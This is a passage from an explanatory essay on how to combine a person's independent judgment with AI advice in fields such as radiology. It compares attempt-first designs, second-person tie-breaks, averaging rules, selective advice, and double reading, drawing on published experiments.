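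But doctors also need their skill while the AI is working, because they have to notice when it is wrong. If the doctors who see advice first slip to 64% and keep treating the advice as before, the accuracy formula gives them 735 right decisions in 1,000 with the AI's help. That is 38 fewer than at the start of the year and 19 fewer than the doctors who answer first. A slip of about three points, to 67%, would cancel the original advantage of seeing the advice first.

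This second calculation probably overstates the harm, because doctors who feel less sure of themselves may follow the AI more often. Doctors who always followed it would be right 80% of the time, however much skill they lost. But they would no longer catch any of its mistakes, and they would have to rely on whatever skill they had left whenever it was switched off.

Both calculations assume that answering first preserves six points of skill, which none of the experiments measured. The lung scan results leave open the possibility that it preserves none. If doctors learn from seeing an AI's advice beside each case, those who see it first may improve as much as those who answer first, and the hospital would have given up the two points without any gain in skill.

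## Are there better ways to use a person's independent judgment?

An attempt-first design involves two separate choices. A hospital gets an independent answer from a radiologist before showing them the AI's, and then asks the same radiologist whether to change it. Discounting happens at the second step, when the radiologist weighs the AI's opinion against their own. The hospital could keep the independent answer but settle disagreements another way, such as by asking a colleague or averaging the two answers. It could also limit advice, or first answers, to the cases where they are most likely to help.

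### Letting a second person decide

To test one such alternative, the "hybrid confirmation tree", Berger and colleagues assembled the ten datasets that supplied the typical rates of following right and wrong advice. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that answer is final. For example, if a radiologist marks a finding as absent and the AI rates it as likely, a colleague reads the X-ray. Nobody has to reconsider an answer they have already given.

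The datasets contain about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting faked videos and predicting re-arrests. Berger and colleagues worked out what every possible pair of people who had judged a case without help would have decided together with the AI. They compared these decisions with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The tie-break method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although in four of them the difference could have been due to chance. The pooled average gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

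The gain comes from cases where the person and the AI disagree. In every 1,000 cases, only the AI was right in roughly 210 and only the person was right in 130. The table applies the average rates to these cases and adds two simple rules for comparison.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right decisions when only the AI was right (210 cases) | Right decisions when only the person was right (130 cases) | Total out of 340 |
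|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 71 (34%) | 104 (80%) | 175 |
| A second person | 149 (71%) | 61 (47%) | 210 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer always stands | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Nobody: the person's answer always stands | 0 | 130 | 130 |

When the AI was right, the second person sided with it about twice as often as people given advice adopted its answer, but the second person was much worse at rejecting its mistakes. Overall, the tie-break method was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. If those two differences stayed the same, the method would be less accurate than advice if the AI were right in fewer than about 53% of cases.

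How the tie-break method compares with AI advice also depends on the second person's skill. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The tie-break method did one to three points worse than AI advice when the second person came from the bottom third, and 6 to 17 points better when they came from the top third, so a hospital might save its senior doctors for disputed cases. In a further comparison, people saw explanations along with the AI advice, in 16 versions. The tie-break method did clearly worse in three of these, all involving fake hotel reviews. People without help got 51% of those reviews right, so a second person was little better than chance.

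The main drawback is that disagreements take up a second person's time. A second person was needed in 20% of cases for expert colonoscopists and in 49% for the hotel reviews.

Nobody in these datasets worked as a tie-breaker. A colleague who knows that a case is in dispute may look at it more carefully than usual, or guess what the other two said. The comparison also covers several ways of giving AI advice. In three datasets people answered first and revised straight away, in three they judged the same cases again later with the AI's help, and in four separate groups worked with and without it. For those four, Berger and colleagues inferred how often people adopted advice from the difference between the groups. They counted the rate as zero for any case on which everyone without advice already agreed with the AI. This lowers the averages, so people may follow opposing advice somewhat more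 often than 34% and 20% of the time, but it does not affect the comparison of final accuracy.

### How much of the gain comes from the extra person?

Some of the tie-break method's advantage may come from extra labour, since it uses two people's knowledge in every disputed case, while AI advice uses only one person's.

If a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, and nobody knows how sure either of them is, a rule can only pick one of them. Always picking the one that is usually more accurate gives that one's accuracy, and tossing a coin gives the average of the two. Doing better than both requires new information, which a second person can supply. In the earlier example, the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and both are right in 560 of 1,000 cases. A second person with the same 70% accuracy would correctly settle 98 of the 140 cases where only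 the first person was right and 168 of the 240 where only the AI was. That makes 826 correct answers, compared with 754 for a typical person with advice and 800 for the AI alone.

In practice, mistakes overlap, and the method is then no longer more accurate than the AI alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to six datasets, and it was less accurate than the AI alone in every one. In the table above, too, always siding with the AI produces as many right decisions as asking a second person. The second person does ensure that a human has approved every decision, with a smaller loss of accuracy than AI advice causes. That matters where the law or professional rules require a human decision, but it is a weaker claim than saying that people and AI do better together.

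The extra person does not fully explain the result either. The same six datasets allow a comparison with a vote among three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree. Replacing one of the people with the AI raised accuracy by 2.3 to 10.4 points and required 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

A fair test would give people with AI advice a colleague too. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) came close in *Does More Advice Help?*, where people judging whether film reviews were positive or negative saw a second opinion beside the AI's. The second opinion reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance, and accuracy did not clearly change. The results were similar whether people were told the second opinion came from a person or from another AI. The task differs from those of Berger and colleagues, but the contrast suggests that an extra opinion may help more if it settles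 the disagreement than if the first person has to weigh it.

When people could request the second opinion instead, those who did so at least once followed the AI's wrong advice less often, without rejecting its correct advice more often. This happened only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI.

### Averaging by a fixed rule

A hospital without a spare colleague could let software combine the radiologist's answer with the AI's. The radiologist records a probability, the AI produces its own, and the software averages them. If the radiologist says 20% and the AI says 70%, the result is 45%. The radiologist has no chance to discount the AI's advice because they don't revise their answer after seeing it.

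For numerical answers, averaging has a mathematical guarantee:

squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (gap between the answers)² ÷ 4

Suppose the finding is real, so the right answer is 100%. The squared errors are 0.64 for the radiologist and 0.09 for the AI, which average 0.365. The squared error of the 45% forecast is about 0.303, which is lower by a quarter of the squared gap between the two answers. Over many cases, averaging therefore never does worse than picking one of the two answers at random, and it does better the more they differ. It can still do worse than always using the more accurate of the two.

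Green and Chen scored forecasts by subtracting the squared error from one, so the formula applies to their results. In the attempt-first group, people's first answers about defendants scored 0.772, and the model scored 0.803. Averaging the two would have scored at least 0.787, while people's own revisions scored 0.782. For loans, averaging would have scored at least 0.811, compared with 0.813 for the revisions. A fixed rule could have done about as well as people, or slightly better, without asking them to revise their answers. But averaging the forecasts about defendants would have beaten the model alone only if the two typically differed by more than about 25 percentage points. People would also stop learning from the model's estimates if the software did the averaging without showing them.

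If the AI is much less accurate than the person, an equal average of their answers is worse than the person's answer alone. Choosing better weights requires records of how accurate the person and the AI have been. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues note that existing methods for learning such weights need a lot of data.

Giving the advice and a person's first forecast equal weight also does not always increase the influence of the advice. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, people who saw a single piece of advice gave it an estimated weight of 0.65 when it came from a company's AI, 0.55 when it came from a personal AI, and 0.55 when it came from a human expert. Averaging the weights person by person instead gives 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44. The first calculation counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first forecast. Equal weighting would therefore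 reduce the influence of the advice by the first calculation and increase it by the second.

Averaging has practical limits too. Software cannot average two different diagnoses, such as pneumonia and heart failure. If a radiologist knows about an operation that the AI has no record of, averaging would halve the effect of that knowledge on the final estimate. People who know the rule can also get around it by exaggerating. Someone who believes the probability is 20% and expects the AI to estimate 70% can report 0%, which lowers the average from 45% to 35%.

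### Answering as someone else would

Another approach leaves the decision with the same person but changes the question. In *When guessing what another person would say is better than giving your own opinion* (2012), Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had people give an estimate and then look at several other people's estimates. Some participants then gave their own best estimate, while others guessed what another judge would estimate. Those who guessed for another judge favoured their own first answer much less, weighted the opinions more equally and were more accurate. A third study, in which nobody recorded a first estimate, had consistent results.

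In their other 2012 paper, people avoided favouring their own view only because they did not know which food they were judging. Answering for someone else works even when people can see the case, so a hospital could try it. After recording "absent" and seeing the AI's rating of 70%, the radiologist would answer a question such as "What would a colleague conclude from this image and this rating?"

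These studies used human advisers, and Dean (2012), in *How to Overcome the Egocentric Bias*, notes that guessing calories is a fairly simple task. Giving all opinions similar weight works well with several advisers of similar quality. With a single AI, this is roughly an equal average, and it fails in the same way when the AI is much worse than the person.

Imagining a colleague's view does not give a person the colleague's knowledge either. Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them* describes 25 experiments by Eyal, Steffel and Epley on guessing other people's thoughts and preferences. Taking the other person's perspective made people more confident but, if anything, less accurate. The calorie method can work even if the guess about the other judge is wrong, because it helps by making people less attached to their first number. Becoming more confident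 without becoming more accurate would still be a problem in a hospital, where doubt is a reason to ask for a second reading.

### Giving advice only in some cases

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) still had people judge first, but held back advice that was unlikely to help. When they reanalysed Green and Chen's results, they found that 66% of people's first forecasts about defendants were already at least as accurate as the model's. When people's first forecast was strictly better than the model's, seeing the model's estimate made their forecast worse 32% of the time.

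Noti and Chen recruited 1,096 people, who each made forecasts for 50 defendants. In one group, a separate program predicted after each first forecast whether the model's estimate would be more accurate than the person's. The program had been trained on 6,250 forecasts from an earlier experiment. If it predicted yes, the person saw the model's estimate and could revise. Otherwise the first forecast was final. Other groups got advice always, never or in randomly chosen cases. A last group got it exactly when the model's estimate was more accurate, which is possible only if the outcome is already known.

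| When people saw the model's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after answering first | 0.770 |
| When the program predicted that it would help | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 0.825 |
| Model alone | about 0.80 |

The program made the right choice in 74% of cases and showed the estimate in 37%. On average, people moved 81% of the way towards the advice when they got it, compared with 32% in the group that always got it. They may have followed it more partly because it was scarce, since among people who got advice in random cases, those who got less of it followed it more closely. But advice in random cases led to worse forecasts than constant advice, so it also mattered which cases came with advice. Someone who figures out how the system works can also take the appearance of advice as a sign that their answer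 is probably wrong.

Selective advice changed which mistakes people made. If any forecast above 30% counts as "high risk", people with selective advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their release terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42%. A hospital using the same method to find cancers might not accept more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms, even if the average score were better.

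Software can also select cases without a first answer. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, used past decisions to estimate how often people go wrong on each kind of case with and without advice:

value of showing advice = expected error rate without advice − expected error rate with it

The software shows advice where this value is highest and never where it is negative. In existing data on fraudulent emails, showing advice every time lowered people's accuracy from about 79% to 76%, while showing it in about 30% of cases raised accuracy to about 81%.

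Giacchetta and colleagues then compared this software with letting people request advice themselves. On blurred images, people were right in 80% of cases when the software chose and 77% when they chose. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which is not a clear difference. People's answers matched the AI's advice on 96% of emails when they had asked for it, but on only 85% when the software had offered it. This gap may have cancelled the benefit of the software's better timing.

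Withholding advice can affect how people treat later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions, always answering before they saw any advice. For half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle questions. Everyone got advice on the last two. Among people who considered themselves skilled with money, 53% of those whose AI had withheld advice earlier adopted its advice, compared with 38% of those who had received advice every time. Among the rest, the shares were 68% and 73%, a difference that could have been due to chance. All the advice was good, so the experiment cannot show whether self-described experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

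Other proposals tailor the timing to the user. The adviser in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) accounts for how likely the person is to accept its recommendation. In a simulation in *When not to help* (2025), users made 91% of decisions correctly with well-timed advice, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The simulated users became less engaged when they received advice they did not need, so the result applies to real users only if they do too.

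A hospital could also ask doctors for a first answer only when the AI is unsure. Suppose an AI is confident in half of its cases and right in 95% of those, but right in only 65% of the rest, while doctors are right in 70% of both kinds. If answering first makes doctors ten percentage points less likely to follow any opposing advice, asking for a first answer on every case lowers accuracy by one point, while asking only when the AI is unsure raises it by a quarter of a point. This small gain disappears if the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. None of these experiments tested the idea, since those that collected first answers did so on every case. Doctors would also soon learn that being asked for a first answer means the AI is unsure.

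### Double reading and forensic science

Medicine already has a procedure for combining fallible opinions on the same case. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists independently read each screening mammogram, as Berger and colleagues note in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. Specialists use similar checks for tissue samples and skin cancer.

Double reading in radiology resembles a decision aid more closely than teaching does. Either reader may be wrong, and neither knows when. The aim is to make the right decision for the patient, whether or not the readers learn from it. A reader who has not seen the other's report cannot be influenced by it. If a third radiologist settles disagreements, neither reader has to give up their own answer, but if the two readers settle them by discussion, each may defend their first reading.

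Double reading therefore supports collecting independent answers, but offers little support for asking the first reader to revise. An attempt-first design lets one of the two readers settle every disagreement between them. The tie-break method is much closer to what screening programmes do.

The comparison is weakest on accuracy. Two radiologists have similar training, so it makes sense to weigh their opinions equally, but an AI may be much better or worse than the person it works with. It may also make different mistakes. In five of the six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, people's answers were more closely related to one another than to the AI's, which makes an AI more useful as a second reader than its accuracy alone would suggest. However, a blind spot in a widely used AI affects patients at every hospital that relies on it, not just the patients of one radiologist.

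Double reading also raises the question of which kind of mistake matters most, which the comparison with education leaves out. A programme that calls a woman back after one suspicious reading misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms than one that requires two. When one reader is an AI, staff can adjust how readily it flags a case. In each of the six datasets, at least one setting gave the tie-break method both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a vote among three people.

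Forensic science offers a different comparison. An examiner comparing a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's print can first record the features visible in the smudge. If they see the suspect's print first, they may find matching features in the smudge that they would otherwise have left out. The early record shows what they could see without looking at the suspect's print.

In some ways, this too is more like a decision aid than a lesson is. The examiner wants the right answer in this case, cannot assume that the suspect is guilty, and works with a print that stays the same whatever they write down. But the examiner needs the suspect's print to make the comparison, while the AI's 70% is another opinion on the question the radiologist has just answered. The suspect's print should not change what the examiner sees in the smudge, so reluctance to revise the early record is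 a strength. A radiologist who looks again because an accurate AI disagrees is responding sensibly to evidence, as Collins argues, and reluctance to revise can leave a patient without a correct diagnosis.

The forensic comparison fits best when the later information should not affect the judgment, such as news that the suspect has confessed. The red triangles in the dog X-ray experiment were close to this kind of information, because they added almost nothing to the percentages beside them. When AI advice carries real information, forensic practice is a reason to record and keep the first answer, but it doesn't help decide how much weight to give the advice afterward.

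Double reading does give such guidance, but only organisations with enough staff can follow it. A veterinary clinic with one vet on duty at night has no independent reader to settle a disagreement between the vet and the AI. If the animal can wait, the vet can send the X-ray to a colleague in the morning. Otherwise, the vet must decide alone whether to change their answer.
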